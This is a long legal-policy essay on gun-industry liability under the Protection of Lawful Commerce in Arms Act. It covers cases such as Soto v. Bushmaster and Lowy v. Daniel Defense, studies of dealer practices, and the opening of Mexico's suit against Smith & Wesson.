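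Both examples concern rules written for the gun trade, but the general words before them are broader. A law against creating a nuisance applies to gun companies in the sense that they have to obey it like everyone else. If applying in that sense is enough, a lawyer could revive many of the old city suits by citing a nuisance statute in place of judge-made nuisance law. If only laws that mention guns count, a maker can avoid liability for reckless conduct that no gun law forbids.

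New York City's suit against Beretta and other companies, filed in 2000, was an early test. The city said the companies had violated the state's criminal nuisance statute, which forbids knowingly or recklessly maintaining a condition that endangers many people. It conceded that the statute was general but argued that it could be applied to gun sales. Weinstein agreed and refused to dismiss the case.

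In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008) the Second Circuit reversed the district judge by two votes to one. The majority thought the word "applicable" was ambiguous on its own, so it looked at the context. It noted that the act's two examples both involve specific rules on selling guns, and reasoned that an exception covering any general statute would defeat the immunity Congress had just created. But the court did not require a statute to mention guns. It accepted three kinds of statute: those that expressly regulate guns, those that courts have applied to gun sales, and those that clearly "implicate the purchase and sale of firearms". Judge Robert Katzmann dissented. He thought the ordinary meaning of "applicable" was clear enough, and would have asked New York's highest court whether the nuisance statute covered this conduct, much as the Second Circuit had consulted that court in *Hamilton*.

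The Ninth Circuit faced a harder version of the problem in *Ileto v. Glock* (2009). In August 1999 Buford Furrow, who could not lawfully have a gun, wounded five people at a Jewish community center in Los Angeles and then killed Joseph Ileto, a postal worker. The victims and Ileto's family accused Glock and others of supplying more guns than the lawful market could absorb and ignoring where the surplus went. The Ninth Circuit let the claims proceed in 2003. After Congress passed PLCAA, the plaintiffs argued that Glock had violated statutes, because California, unlike most states, has codified its general law of negligence and nuisance.

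The court disagreed, again with one judge dissenting in part. It held that Congress had meant to stop general tort claims, and that a state's general tort law was still general tort law after the state put it in a statute. This seems to me a correct reading of what Congress wanted.

If putting negligence law in a statute were enough to lift immunity, Glock would have been immune in a state where judges make that law but not in California, although the rule of reasonable care is much the same in both. The claims against China North Industries, a Chinese manufacturer, survived because PLCAA protects only manufacturers with a federal license, which it did not have.

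In *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity*, Levin and Lytton take the opposite view. They argue that courts have misread the act, which they say bars claims based on judge-made law and allows claims based on statutes. Their reading fits Congress's complaint that judges were making policy, since legislatures write statutes. It fits California's code less well, because that code mostly restates what judges had already decided.

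Neither appellate ruling ended every suit. In 2007, an Indiana appeals court let Gary's case continue because the city had also alleged violations of gun-sale statutes, which is why the case could last two decades after the act passed. Plaintiffs have since tried to use the exception by alleging violations of consumer-protection law, as the Sandy Hook families did against Remington, or aiding and abetting of illegal sales, as Mexico did against Smith & Wesson. Some states, beginning with New York, have written new statutes to fit the exception.

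### Are magazines part of the gun?

A plaintiff can also avoid PLCAA if the product is not a "qualified product." Most disputes on this point have been about detachable magazines, the spring-loaded boxes that feed cartridges into a gun. PLCAA covers a "component part" of a gun but does not mention accessories. *Is Your Lawsuit a Qualified Civil Liability Action*, a guide from Everytown Law, the litigation arm of a gun control group, lists detachable magazines among the products whose status parties have disputed.

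In 2022, a Nevada judge sided with the families of five people killed in an Ohio mass shooting in their suit against Kyung Chang Industry USA (KCI USA), which made the gunman's large-capacity magazine. The judge held that the magazine was an accessory and not a component part, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gun Magazine Maker Can Be Liable in Ohio Mass Shooting Lawsuit* (2022). KCI USA took the issue to the U.S. Supreme Court in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023), but the Court's first substantive opinion on PLCAA, in Mexico's case two years later, was about the predicate exception.

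The same dispute arose in Kentucky, after a man bought an AR-15 rifle and killed five people at a Louisville bank six days later. Louisville Public Media (2025) reported that the survivors and families could proceed against the shop, a distributor and Magpul, which made the magazines, sight and grip. The judge had found that PLCAA did not cover Magpul's products. In July 2026 Magpul asked the judge's successor to reconsider. Magpul (2026) argued that PLCAA barred the claims, and that it had sold the products to a licensed distributor, which sold them to a licensed shop. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Everytown Law (2026) replied that the first judge had already decided the issue correctly.

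*Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA* (Knighton, 2026), published on a gun-rights website, reported an October 2026 ruling that PLCAA does not cover magazines. The distinction the Nevada judge drew would support that result. A shooter can replace a rifle's thirty-round magazine with a ten-round one, and the rifle is still complete. Makers can fairly answer that a semiautomatic rifle with no magazine cannot work as its designers intended. A court could accept both points by treating the magazine that comes with a gun as a component and a larger one bought separately as an accessory. A plaintiff suing the maker of an unprotected magazine would still have to prove duty, breach and causation.

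### For and against immunity

Supporters of PLCAA argued first that legislatures should decide gun policy. Courts hear one dispute at a time, and a verdict in Brooklyn could have changed how companies sold guns in Georgia, where voters had chosen laxer laws. This objection is serious against suits that ask a judge to redesign an industry, but weaker against a claim that a shop sold to an obvious straw purchaser, because legislatures have already forbidden such sales. PLCAA took power from state legislatures as well as judges, at least where the states' general negligence or nuisance laws would have allowed a suit.

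Supporters' other main argument in Congress was that the cost of litigation could raise the price of guns, and that a single successful suit might destroy the industry. Opponents answered that gun companies had been defendants in only 57 of about 10 million tort suits between 1993 and 2003, and that most of the companies were privately owned, so outsiders could not check their legal bills. The industry's trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, still argues that lawsuits threaten the industry financially. Its general counsel, Lawrence Keane, told The Shooting Wire (2026) that New Jersey wanted to "bankrupt firearm manufacturers and sellers through frivolous lawsuits".

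The number of suits is a poor measure of the danger to the companies, since Chicago alone had asked for $433 million. But plaintiffs had won very little by 2005. The Foxes had lost their award on appeal, and the Washington sniper settlement cost Bushmaster less than $1 million. A stronger worry is that a company can win every case and still go bankrupt from legal fees, but without the companies' accounts it is hard to say how close any of them came to bankruptcy.

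Senator Dianne Feinstein complained that the bill gave gun companies an immunity "no other industry in America has today". Larry Craig, its sponsor, denied that it was an immunity bill. NRA-ILA's *PLCAA Ruling Exposes Weak Arguments for Gun Industry Liability* (2024), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, also denies that the immunity is complete or unique. The association has a point, since the law has six exceptions and federal law also limits suits against vaccine makers and websites. But people injured by vaccines can claim from a federal compensation fund, while most shooting victims with no claim against the seller are left to sue the shooter.

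Giffords, a gun control group, argues that by sparing careless companies from paying for the harm they contribute to, the act lets them undercut competitors that spend money on precautions. Smith & Wesson's experience in 2000 suggests that precautions can put a company at a disadvantage, though customers punished it for political reasons rather than for its prices.

Congress could have met some of these objections with a narrower immunity. Senator Carl Levin proposed letting victims sue where a company's recklessness or gross negligence was a proximate cause of death or injury. Earlier versions of the bill included his amendment, but the final act left it out. With the amendment, the act would still have protected a maker that merely failed to foresee a crime, but not one that kept supplying a shop it knew was crooked.

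A 2024 study by Mark Gius, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that PLCAA increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on long guns. However, the act took effect in every state on the same day, and Americans had other reasons to buy more handguns after 2005, so it is difficult to know how much of the increase the act caused.

### The straw purchase at Badger Guns

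On May 2, 2009, Julius Burton and Jacob Collins went to Badger Guns, a shop in West Milwaukee, Wisconsin. Burton was eighteen, and federal law forbids licensed dealers to sell handguns to anyone under twenty-one. He was paying Collins, who was old enough, $40 to buy one for him. In front of the clerk, Burton pointed out the pistol he wanted, a .40 caliber Taurus. Collins first indicated on the federal form that he was not the real buyer, then changed his answer. The clerk sold him the pistol, and Collins gave it to Burton.

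About five weeks later two Milwaukee police officers, Bryan Norberg and Graham Kunisch, stopped Burton for riding a bicycle on the sidewalk. Burton shot both of them in the head. Norberg recovered enough to keep working as an officer. Kunisch lost an eye and part of his brain, and had to retire.

The officers sued the shop. Its lawyers said Collins and Burton had deceived the clerk, while the officers' lawyers said the signs of a straw purchase were impossible to miss. In October 2015 a jury found the shop negligent and awarded the officers nearly $6 million, including $730,000 in punitive damages. The parties reportedly settled afterwards for about $1 million instead of going through an appeal.

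One of the two reasons PLCAA did not protect the shop was negligent entrustment. The act defines this as supplying a gun to someone who the seller knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to use it dangerously, and who then does. Collins never shot anybody, so the definition would fit badly if he were the only customer. But Burton chose the gun at the counter, and the jury could regard him as the person the shop was really supplying.

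The other reason was the predicate exception. Helping a buyer lie on the federal form about who the gun is for is almost exactly the first example in the act. The second example fits less well, because it concerns people such as felons, whom federal law bars from having guns at all, and Burton was only too young to buy a handgun from a dealer. That did not matter, because the list of examples is not complete and the ban on selling handguns to people under twenty-one is plainly a law about gun sales. The officers had to show that the shop had acted knowingly, so the changed form and the surveillance video helped them much more than statistics about trafficking would have.

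Such trials are rare, and the only earlier one under PLCAA to reach a jury ended in a win for an Alaska gun shop. More recently the courts have allowed some larger claims. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2025) announced that its suit accusing the retailer Fleet Farm of ignoring red flags and selling to straw purchasers would go to trial. ABC News' *Ghost gun company ordered to pay $100M in death of Kentucky teen* (2026) reported that a company that had sold a teenager a pistol-building kit online was ordered in July 2026 to pay more than $100 million over the teenager's death. In each of these cases, as in Badger's, the defendant had dealt directly with the buyer.

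### How few shops supply most traced guns

Badger had been notorious for years before Burton went there. Police traced 537 guns to it in 2005, more than to any other shop in the country. Ownership passed among relatives and associates, and each new owner started with a new license and a clean record. ATF did not revoke the license until 2011.

Few shops have a record like this. ATF reported in *Commerce in Firearms in the United States* (2000) that about 83,200 retail dealers and pawnbrokers held licenses in 1998. Of these, 1,020 (1.2%) accounted for 57% of the crime guns that ATF traced to active dealers that year. About 85% had no traces. By the early 2020s, ATF was demanding extra records from dealers that had at least 25 guns traced in one year, each within three years of its sale. Roughly 1,300 shops met that threshold.

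A shop with many traces may just sell many guns, as the makers objected in the NAACP case, so these figures alone don't show which dealers are bad. Many license holders in 1998 sold few guns or none. Traces per thousand sales would be a fairer measure, but calculating it requires knowing how many guns each shop sells.

California keeps such records. Wintemute, Cook and Wright used them in *Risk Factors Among Handgun Retailers for Frequent and Disproportionate Sales of Guns Used in Violent and Firearm Related Crimes* (2005) to compare several hundred of the state's busier retailers. Sales volume mattered a great deal, but a shop's guns also turned up in crimes more often if a larger share of its would-be customers had failed background checks. Some shops evidently attract riskier customers than others. This gives a supplier a reason to look more closely at those shops, though it does not prove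 that they are breaking the law.

### What happened when dealers changed

Daniel Webster, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues studied Badger to learn whether a dealer's own precautions reduce the supply of guns to criminals. In the late 1990s the shop, then called Badger Outdoors, sold more than half of the guns that Milwaukee police recovered from criminals soon after a retail sale. In May 1999, days after a report publicized this record, the shop announced that it would stop selling small, cheap handguns.

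In *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals* (2006), Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli counted the guns that police recovered within a year of sale, before and after the announcement. A short time between sale and recovery suggests that a gun went fairly directly from the shop to a criminal. Recoveries of new cheap handguns fell by 96%, and those of all new guns from Badger by about three-quarters. Across Milwaukee, the number of new crime guns fell by 44%.

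However, a second study, *Temporal Association Between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns to Criminals in Milwaukee* (Webster et al., 2012), found that while the policy lasted, new crime guns from Badger fell by 68% but those from other dealers rose by 43%. Some buyers apparently went elsewhere. Suppose that Badger had supplied 60 of every 100 such guns before the change and other dealers 40. Afterwards Badger would supply about 19 and the others about 57, so the total would fall from 100 to 76. That 24% reduction is still useful, but it is only about a third of the 68% one would expect if every dealer's numbers had fallen as Badger's did.

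 In this example the other shops replace 17 of the 41 guns that Badger stops supplying.

The 2012 study also followed Badger after 2003, when Congress adopted the Tiahrt Amendments, budget provisions that restricted the release of ATF's trace data and eased some of the pressure on dealers. The number of new crime guns from the shop then tripled. Badger may have become careless once nobody could publish its record, but this is one shop, and PLCAA became law two years later, so the study cannot separate the effects of secrecy, immunity and whatever else changed at Badger.

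Undercover stings and lawsuits give a broader test because they put pressure on several dealers at once. *Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals* (Webster, Bulzacchelli, Zeoli and Vernick, 2006) examines stings in and around Chicago, Detroit and Gary. Police posed as straw purchasers, and the authorities then publicized the results and sued the dealers. The researchers again counted guns recovered within a year of sale, and compared the trends with those in cities without stings.

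In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46%, with a margin of error from 31% to 59%. Detroit saw a more gradual decline, and Gary saw no significant change. The comparison cities had no similar drop at the time of the Chicago and Detroit stings, so a national trend is an unlikely explanation. But the stings, the suits and the publicity came so close together that nobody can tell which of them deterred the dealers.

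New York City tried the same approach after PLCAA. In 2006 it sued 27 dealers in five other states, after its investigators staged straw purchases in their shops. PLCAA allowed the suits because the city accused the dealers of knowingly breaking federal law on gun sales. Most of the dealers settled and let a court-appointed monitor supervise them. Webster and Vernick (2013), in a chapter of *Reducing Gun Violence in America*, studied ten of the dealers, all in Georgia, and found that a gun they sold was about 84% less likely to turn up in a New York crime after the suits than before. Ten shops are a small sample, and traffickers may have moved to other dealers, as they seem to have done in Milwaukee.

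All these studies count recovered guns, not shootings. A criminal who cannot get a new pistol may steal one or buy an old one, so a 46% fall in new crime guns could mean a much smaller fall in violence, or none. The studies also examine pressure on dealers, who sell directly to buyers. No comparable study has tested what happens when a manufacturer imposes controls on its dealers, because the largest attempt, Smith & Wesson's code of conduct, lapsed before it could have much effect.

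## The Sandy Hook families against Remington, and later suits over marketing

Gun makers rarely sell directly to the public, but they do advertise to it. A shooting victim who cannot show that the maker knew of a crooked dealer may therefore still have a claim over how the maker promoted the gun. Families in Newtown, Connecticut, brought the best-known suit of this kind.

On December 14, 2012, twenty-year-old Adam Lanza killed his mother, Nancy, at their home in Newtown. He then drove to Sandy Hook Elementary School, where he killed twenty children and six adults before shooting himself. In less than five minutes he fired 154 rounds from a Bushmaster XM15-E2S, a semiautomatic rifle of the AR-15 type. His mother had bought it to share with him, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Declines Gunmaker’s Appeal in Sandy Hook Shooting Case* (Walsh, 2019). Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand,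 had sold the rifle to a distributor, which sold it to the shop where Nancy Lanza bought it in 2010.

In December 2014 the families of nine of the dead sued Remington as well as the distributor and the shop. They accused the companies of negligent entrustment and of violating the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act, a consumer-protection statute that forbids unfair or deceptive conduct in business.

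### Entrusting a rifle to the public

Negligent entrustment normally requires that the supplier had reason to distrust a particular person. The families did not claim that the distributor, the shop or Nancy Lanza was likely to shoot anyone, and none of the companies knew anything about her son. So the families argued that the companies had entrusted the rifle to civilians as a group. They said that the AR-15 is a military design with little use for hunting or home defense, and that anyone who sells such rifles to the public should expect that a few buyers, or people close to them, will commit massacres.

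The trial judge rejected this theory in 2016, and in March 2019 the Connecticut Supreme Court agreed with her in *Soto v. Bushmaster*. The justices declined to extend the tort to a whole class of buyers. The families' version would have made every sale of an AR-15 to a civilian wrongful, however carefully the shop had checked the buyer. A jury would then in effect be banning the sales themselves, which a legislature can do more openly. Connecticut's legislature did ban the sale of most such rifles in 2013, a few months after the shooting.

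The families' claim under the consumer-protection act that selling the rifle to civilians at all was an unfair trade practice had the same weakness. The act gives plaintiffs three years to sue, and the families had waited more than four years after the sale. The court therefore held that this claim came too late, which left the claim about advertising.

### What the Bushmaster advertisements showed

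Remington had promoted the rifle as "the ultimate combat weapons system". One advertisement showed soldiers patrolling a jungle and promised that Bushmaster would deliver when the owner had to perform under pressure. Another read "Forces of opposition, bow down. You are single-handedly outnumbered." A separate campaign, which drew a lot of attention after the shooting, told men who bought a Bushmaster to consider their "man card" reissued.

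None of these advertisements tells anyone to commit a crime, but the families argued that a civilian has no lawful occasion to go on a combat mission, so a company that sells him a rifle for that purpose is promoting something illegal. The line about being single-handedly outnumbered helped them most, because it seems to celebrate one man with a rifle overpowering a crowd. A maker can answer that many customers enjoy military equipment without wanting to attack anyone, just as many people who buy divers' watches never dive. Both readings are plausible, and choosing between such readings is part of a jury's job.

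The trial judge had thrown out the advertising claim for a different reason. She thought the consumer-protection act protected only people with some business relationship to the defendant, such as customers and competitors, and the Newtown victims had none. The state supreme court disagreed, holding that anyone injured by an unfair practice can sue under the act, including for physical injuries.

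### Four votes to three on the predicate exception

The families still had to show that PLCAA did not bar their suit. They relied on the predicate exception, which refers to statutes "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. Connecticut's act covers every kind of business and does not mention guns.

Justice Richard Palmer wrote for the four justices in the majority. He gave "applicable" its ordinary meaning, so a law could apply to gun marketing even if it also governed other things. He also pointed out that no federal statute dealt specifically with gun advertising when Congress passed PLCAA, yet Congress included the word "marketing" in the exception. That word would have covered very little if only gun-specific laws counted. States had long used their general consumer-protection laws to regulate advertising, and Palmer doubted that Congress would have taken that power away without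 saying so.

Chief Justice Richard Robinson and two other justices dissented. He agreed with the federal appeals courts that had read the exception narrowly in New York City's suit and in *Ileto*. A consumer-protection act forbids whatever a court finds unfair, so Robinson feared that lawyers could present almost any claim against a gun company as a violation of such an act.

Robinson's worry is fair, but unlike the nuisance and negligence statutes in the two federal cases, Connecticut's act is about how companies sell and advertise, which the exception specifically mentions. The majority also allowed only one claim to proceed, that Remington had marketed the rifle to civilians for criminal purposes and so contributed to the killings. Levin and Lytton's view that PLCAA allows claims based on statutes would lead to the same result.

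Remington asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case. The Court refused in November 2019, as Walsh reported, and the claim went back to the trial judge. Such a refusal is not a ruling on the law, so the disagreement between Connecticut and the federal courts remained.

### The $73 million settlement

By then Remington was in financial trouble. It had filed for bankruptcy in March 2018, with heavy debts and falling sales, and it filed again in July 2020. Several buyers then took over its brands and factories. The lawsuit is very unlikely to have been the main cause of the first bankruptcy, since a judge had dismissed it in 2016 and the families' appeal was still undecided.

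In July 2021 the families turned down an offer of about $33 million. In February 2022 they settled for $73 million, or roughly $8 million for each of the nine families. Four insurers that had covered Remington paid all of it, which was the full amount of coverage available. The families also insisted on and won the right to publish thousands of pages of the company's internal documents, including material on how it had marketed the rifle. A verdict would not necessarily have given them that right.

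The settlement does not prove liability, because no jury or court decided whether the advertisements were unfair or whether they had caused the shooting. Insurers settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk that a jury, thinking of the twenty children killed, will award more than the policies cover. The National Shooting Sports Foundation emphasized this point, and said that the families had never produced evidence that advertising influenced either Nancy Lanza's purchase or her son's crimes. The Connecticut majority had itself warned that proving the link could be a "Herculean task".

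Even so, lawyers for other victims now had a model. Families of people shot at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in 2022 sued Smith & Wesson over its marketing, and families from Uvalde, Texas, sued Daniel Defense, which made the rifle used at Robb Elementary School. Mexico also included marketing in its suit against Smith & Wesson and other gun makers. A case over a shooting at a school in Washington, D.C., has raised the question of causation most sharply.

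### The shooting at the Edmund Burke School

On April 22, 2022, a twenty-three-year-old man from Fairfax, Virginia, fired about 239 shots from an apartment overlooking the Edmund Burke School. Karen Lowy was shot while waiting in her car to pick up her daughter. Doctors had to resuscitate her twice, and she has a lasting brain injury. Antonio Harris, a security guard who had served twenty-six years in the city's police department, lost a kidney and much of his liver. The gunman killed himself before the police reached him.

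Lowy and Harris sued in federal court in Virginia in 2023. They named more than a dozen companies whose products the gunman had owned, including rifle makers such as Daniel Defense, the magazine maker Magpul, and two ammunition companies. They mainly claimed that the companies had violated Virginia's false-advertising statute and its Consumer Protection Act. They also accused some companies of negligence and of breaking federal and state machine-gun laws.

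According to the appeals court's majority opinion in *Karen Lowy v. Daniel Defense, LLC* (King, 2026), the plaintiffs alleged that the companies aimed their advertising at impulsive young men, using social media and references to brands popular with children. The companies allegedly sold a "warrior mentality," put no age limits on their social media accounts, and in some posts promoted illegal uses or modifications of guns. The plaintiffs also said the companies knew that young men with rifles like those advertised kept committing mass shootings, and that demand for their products rose after each one.

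The plaintiffs alleged much less about what the gunman himself had seen. They alleged that he bought products online and came across the companies' advertisements there. They also alleged that the advertising influenced him while he planned the attack, but only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believed this without direct knowledge of it.

### Why the trial court dismissed the case

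The trial judge, Claude Hilton, dismissed the whole case in July 2024. His main reason was that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Under Article III of the Constitution, a plaintiff must have an injury that is "fairly traceable" to the defendant's conduct and that a court could remedy. The dispute was only about traceability.

Hilton thought that when a third person inflicts the injury, the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct had a "determinative or coercive effect" on that person. He considered it speculation that the gunman had relied on the advertising. He also saw nothing to suggest that an advertisement had made the gunman attack a school, even if one had persuaded him to buy a rifle.

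Hilton's first point is awkward for the plaintiffs and may remain so after the dispute over standing is settled. Courts let plaintiffs plead on information and belief when the defendant holds the evidence, because the plaintiffs can expect to get it from the defendant later. But a gun company is unlikely to know which posts a stranger looked at. The best evidence would be on the gunman's phone and computer, if the police kept them.

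Having found that he had no power to hear the case, Hilton went on to rule that PLCAA barred every claim as well.

### What the Fourth Circuit decided

On February 11, 2026, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighboring states, reversed the ruling on standing 2–1. Judge Robert King wrote that Hilton had used too strict a test. A determinative or coercive effect on a third person's decisions can connect a defendant with that person's act, but so can a "predictable effect" on those decisions.

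The majority took this second test from the Supreme Court's 2019 census decision. Several states had challenged a plan to ask everyone about citizenship, arguing that some households with noncitizens would not respond and that the states would then lose federal money and perhaps seats in Congress. Failing to answer the census is unlawful, so the states' injury also depended on other people breaking the law. The Supreme Court still found the injury traceable to the government, because those households would likely react in a predictable way.

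The census case helps the gun victims, but the comparison is imperfect. The states had figures showing that noncitizen households answered less often, and they needed only some of many thousands of households not to respond. Lowy and Harris have to connect a body of advertising with one man. It may be predictable that advertising that glorifies violence will eventually reach somebody who acts on it, but not that this viewer would.

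King put great weight on how early the case was. Before any evidence has come in, a judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations, and the burden of showing traceability is "relatively modest". He stressed that this burden is lower than the burden of proving causation in a tort case. The Fourth Circuit held only that the plaintiffs may try to prove their case in federal court, not that the advertising caused the shooting.

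The majority did not rule on PLCAA. A judge who lacks the power to hear a case may not rule on its merits, so the majority treated Hilton's discussion of PLCAA as advisory and set it aside. It also noted that he had relied on PLCAA to dismiss the claims against three companies that had not asked him to do so. The Fourth Circuit has not yet decided whether Virginia's consumer laws fit the predicate exception, as Connecticut's did.

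Judge Marvin Quattlebaum dissented. He would have upheld the dismissal because the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged proximate cause, which is a stricter requirement than traceability.

### The makers' petition to the Supreme Court

The companies asked the Supreme Court to review the case (No. 26-60). Murphy, Rowen and Garcia (2026) argued for them in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* that the plaintiffs could not trace their injuries to speech the gunman was not even alleged to have seen. They added that thousands of other people had seen it without attempting mass murder. They relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that a "distant (even if predictable)" ripple effect is not enough for standing, and said that the federal appeals courts disagreed about the right test.

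The plaintiffs did allege, on information and belief, that the gunman had seen the advertising, so the lawyers somewhat overstate their case when they claim that nobody alleged it. Elsewhere in the petition they say more carefully that the plaintiffs had not *plausibly* alleged it. The lawyers' other facts are harder to answer. The gunman bought everything lawfully, mostly from shops that are not defendants. The plaintiffs sued the maker of every such product he had bought, without claiming that he used each one in the attack. A company whose ammunition magazine stayed in its box would have contributed to the shooting only by generally influencing his state of mind.

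Murphy and colleagues also argued that PLCAA, proximate cause and the First Amendment should each defeat the suit. But they asked the Court only about standing, so a victory for the makers would have kept such claims out of federal courts without settling the other issues. State courts do not have to follow Article III, so the Newtown families, who had sued in state court, never faced this obstacle.

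West Virginia, 21 other states, the National Shooting Sports Foundation and the National Rifle Association supported the petition. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Daniel Defense, LLC, et al., Petitioners v. Karen Lowy* (2026), shows that the victims at first waived their right to respond. But in August the Court asked them for a response, which suggests that at least one justice took an interest. The justices were due to discuss the petition on December 4.

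The Supreme Court declined to halt the suits on December 7, 2026, according to *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight* (Edwards, 2026), published on a gun-rights website. *SCOTUS Gun Watch 12/7/2026* (Duke Center for Firearms Law, 2026) counted fifteen gun-related petitions that the Court denied that morning without comment from any justice.

The case can now continue in the trial court, where PLCAA will probably come up again soon. Hilton has already said that it bars every claim. If he repeats that ruling, the Fourth Circuit may have to decide whether to follow the Connecticut majority or the federal courts that read the exception more narrowly. The victims have proposed an amended complaint alleging that the gunman bought some products directly from two of the defendants, FosTecH and Torkmag. Those companies may have records of dealing with him, which would be better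 evidence than a guess about what he saw on social media.

### Must the gunman have seen the advertisement?

Standing allows a plaintiff to sue, but to win, Lowy and Harris would also have to prove factual and proximate cause. Whether they must show that the gunman saw a particular advertisement depends on how they allege the advertising led to the injury.

The most ambitious claim is that advertising made a man decide to kill. Plaintiffs would need to show that he saw the advertising, or at least picked up its message from people who had. Evidence might include his browsing history, his purchases or something he wrote. Plaintiffs would also have to show that he was not already set on violence for other reasons, and with most mass shooters, investigators have had many other possible reasons to consider.

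A more modest claim is that the man would have attacked anyway, but with a less deadly weapon. The Newtown families made a similar argument. They suggested that Adam Lanza, who had once hoped to join the Army Rangers, chose the Bushmaster from several guns because its military image appealed to him. The plaintiffs in *Lowy* likewise allege that the advertising increased the violence by leading the gunman to products he thought suited mass killing.

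This claim requires a comparison with the weapon the killer would otherwise have used, not proof that advertising made him a murderer. More people may die if an advertisement persuades a man to take an AR-15 to a school instead of a pistol, but the victims are no worse off if it persuades him to buy one company's AR-15 instead of a competitor's nearly identical one. Much advertising is of the second kind, since companies spend heavily to take customers from each other.

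Sometimes the person who sees the advertisement is not the person who shoots. Nancy Lanza chose and paid for the Bushmaster. If its advertising persuaded her to buy it, and her son then used whatever rifle was in the house, the advertising could have contributed to the shooting even if he never saw it. But the claim was about marketing for criminal purposes. If she wanted a rifle for trips to the shooting range with her son, she might have chosen the Bushmaster for its reputation for reliability, and the unlawful part of the message would have made no difference.

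The plaintiffs in *Lowy* also claim more broadly that "years of conditioning" by the whole industry have shaped would-be killers. On this theory, it hardly matters which advertisement anyone saw. The theory has some basis, because advertisers do try to change what large numbers of people want. But the plaintiffs face the same problem as those in *Hamilton* of connecting a general danger with particular companies.

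Some arithmetic shows why evidence about the public at large may not be enough. Let r be the rate of such attacks with the advertising divided by the rate without it. If the attacks are otherwise alike, the chance that the advertising was needed for any one of them is

(r − 1) / r

Suppose, with invented figures, that there would be ten attacks in a decade without the advertising and fifteen with it. Then r is 1.5, and the chance that the advertising caused any given attack is one in three. The advertising would have caused five attacks, yet no single victim could show that it more likely than not caused his or her own injury. A victim could show that only if r were greater than 2 or if there were evidence about the particular gunman. Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for gun advertising.

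Proximate cause is a smaller obstacle than it looks if the plaintiff can prove the factual link between the advertisement and the shooting. If an advertisement is unlawful because it encourages violence, that violence can hardly excuse the maker, just as a theft does not excuse a driver who left his van running. A court might still find a lone gunman's decision too remote from a picture on social media, as Quattlebaum apparently did.

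### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment restricts the government, but it can also apply to lawsuits between private parties. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court has treated an award of damages for speech as a restriction by the state, because the state's courts enforce it. Gun makers can therefore argue that they have a constitutional right to advertise a lawful product, and that a jury cannot punish them for pictures of soldiers on the ground that a disturbed man might find them exciting.

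Commercial advertising has less protection than political speech. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the First Amendment does not protect an advertisement that is misleading or concerns unlawful activity. The government may restrict a truthful advertisement about something lawful only if the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. A gun maker has a good chance of winning under this second part. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not ban gun advertising attractive to minors, because minors may lawfully use guns for hunting and target practice, and the state had not shown that the ban would reduce crime or violence.

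The victims reply that promoting unlawful use is not protected. That reply fits the Newtown claim well, because the Connecticut majority had limited the claim to marketing for criminal purposes. But it is hard to decide when an advertisement promotes crime. Two older cases about the magazine *Soldier of Fortune* show how much an advertisement's wording can matter.

A man advertised himself in Soldier of Fortune magazine as a "gun for hire" and a professional mercenary who was "very private" and would consider all jobs. A reader hired him to have a business associate killed. The dead man's sons sued the magazine, and in 1992 a federal appeals court upheld an award of more than $4 million. It held that the First Amendment allowed liability because the advertisement on its face would have alerted a careful publisher to a clear and unreasonable danger. In 1989 another federal appeals court had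 overturned a $9.4 million verdict against the same magazine over a different murder. The advertisement in that case offered Vietnam veterans for "high risk assignments", which could have meant lawful work as bodyguards.

In both cases causation was simple, because the person who ordered the murder had answered the advertisement. The Bushmaster slogans are closer to the second advertisement than the first. "Bow down" is aggressive, but it does not offer a crime for sale, and a judge could easily find it too ambiguous to lose its protection. Murphy and colleagues also cite *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which protects even open advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. No gun advertisement in these cases comes close to meeting that standard, so the victims have to persuade courts to apply the less protective rules for commercial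 speech.

The Virginia plaintiffs have another route because they accuse the companies of deception, and a misleading advertisement has no protection even if it promotes nothing illegal. But they will have to identify what was false. As Murphy and colleagues describe the theory, pictures of servicemen using the products implied something untrue about how civilians could use them. They plainly think this far-fetched, and most people who see a soldier in an advertisement do not conclude that they may lawfully act as soldiers do.

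The allegation about illegal modifications is more promising. A company that advertises an unlawful alteration to a rifle is literally promoting unlawful activity, so its free-speech defense is weak. According to the petition, the gunman had illegally modified some of what he bought, and the plaintiffs believe he looked online for instructions on assembling his weapons. They have not shown that he learned to make the modifications from any of the defendants' posts. If he did, and the modification let him fire faster, they could connect a particular advertisement to particular injuries.

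## Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson

The Mexican government brought the first PLCAA case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided. Mexico has a single gun shop, on an army base, and issues fewer than fifty gun permits a year. Yet gun homicides there rose from fewer than 2,500 in 2003 to about 23,000 in 2019. *Estados Unidos Mexicanos v. Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc.* (2024), an opinion from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, records Mexico's claim that 70 to 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States.

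On August 4, 2021, Mexico sued seven gun makers (Smith & Wesson, Barrett, Beretta, Century, Colt, Glock and Sturm Ruger) and one distributor, Witmer, in a federal court in Massachusetts, then Smith & Wesson's home state. It wanted money for what gun violence had cost it in medical care, policing, courts and lost investment, and a court order making the companies change how they did business.

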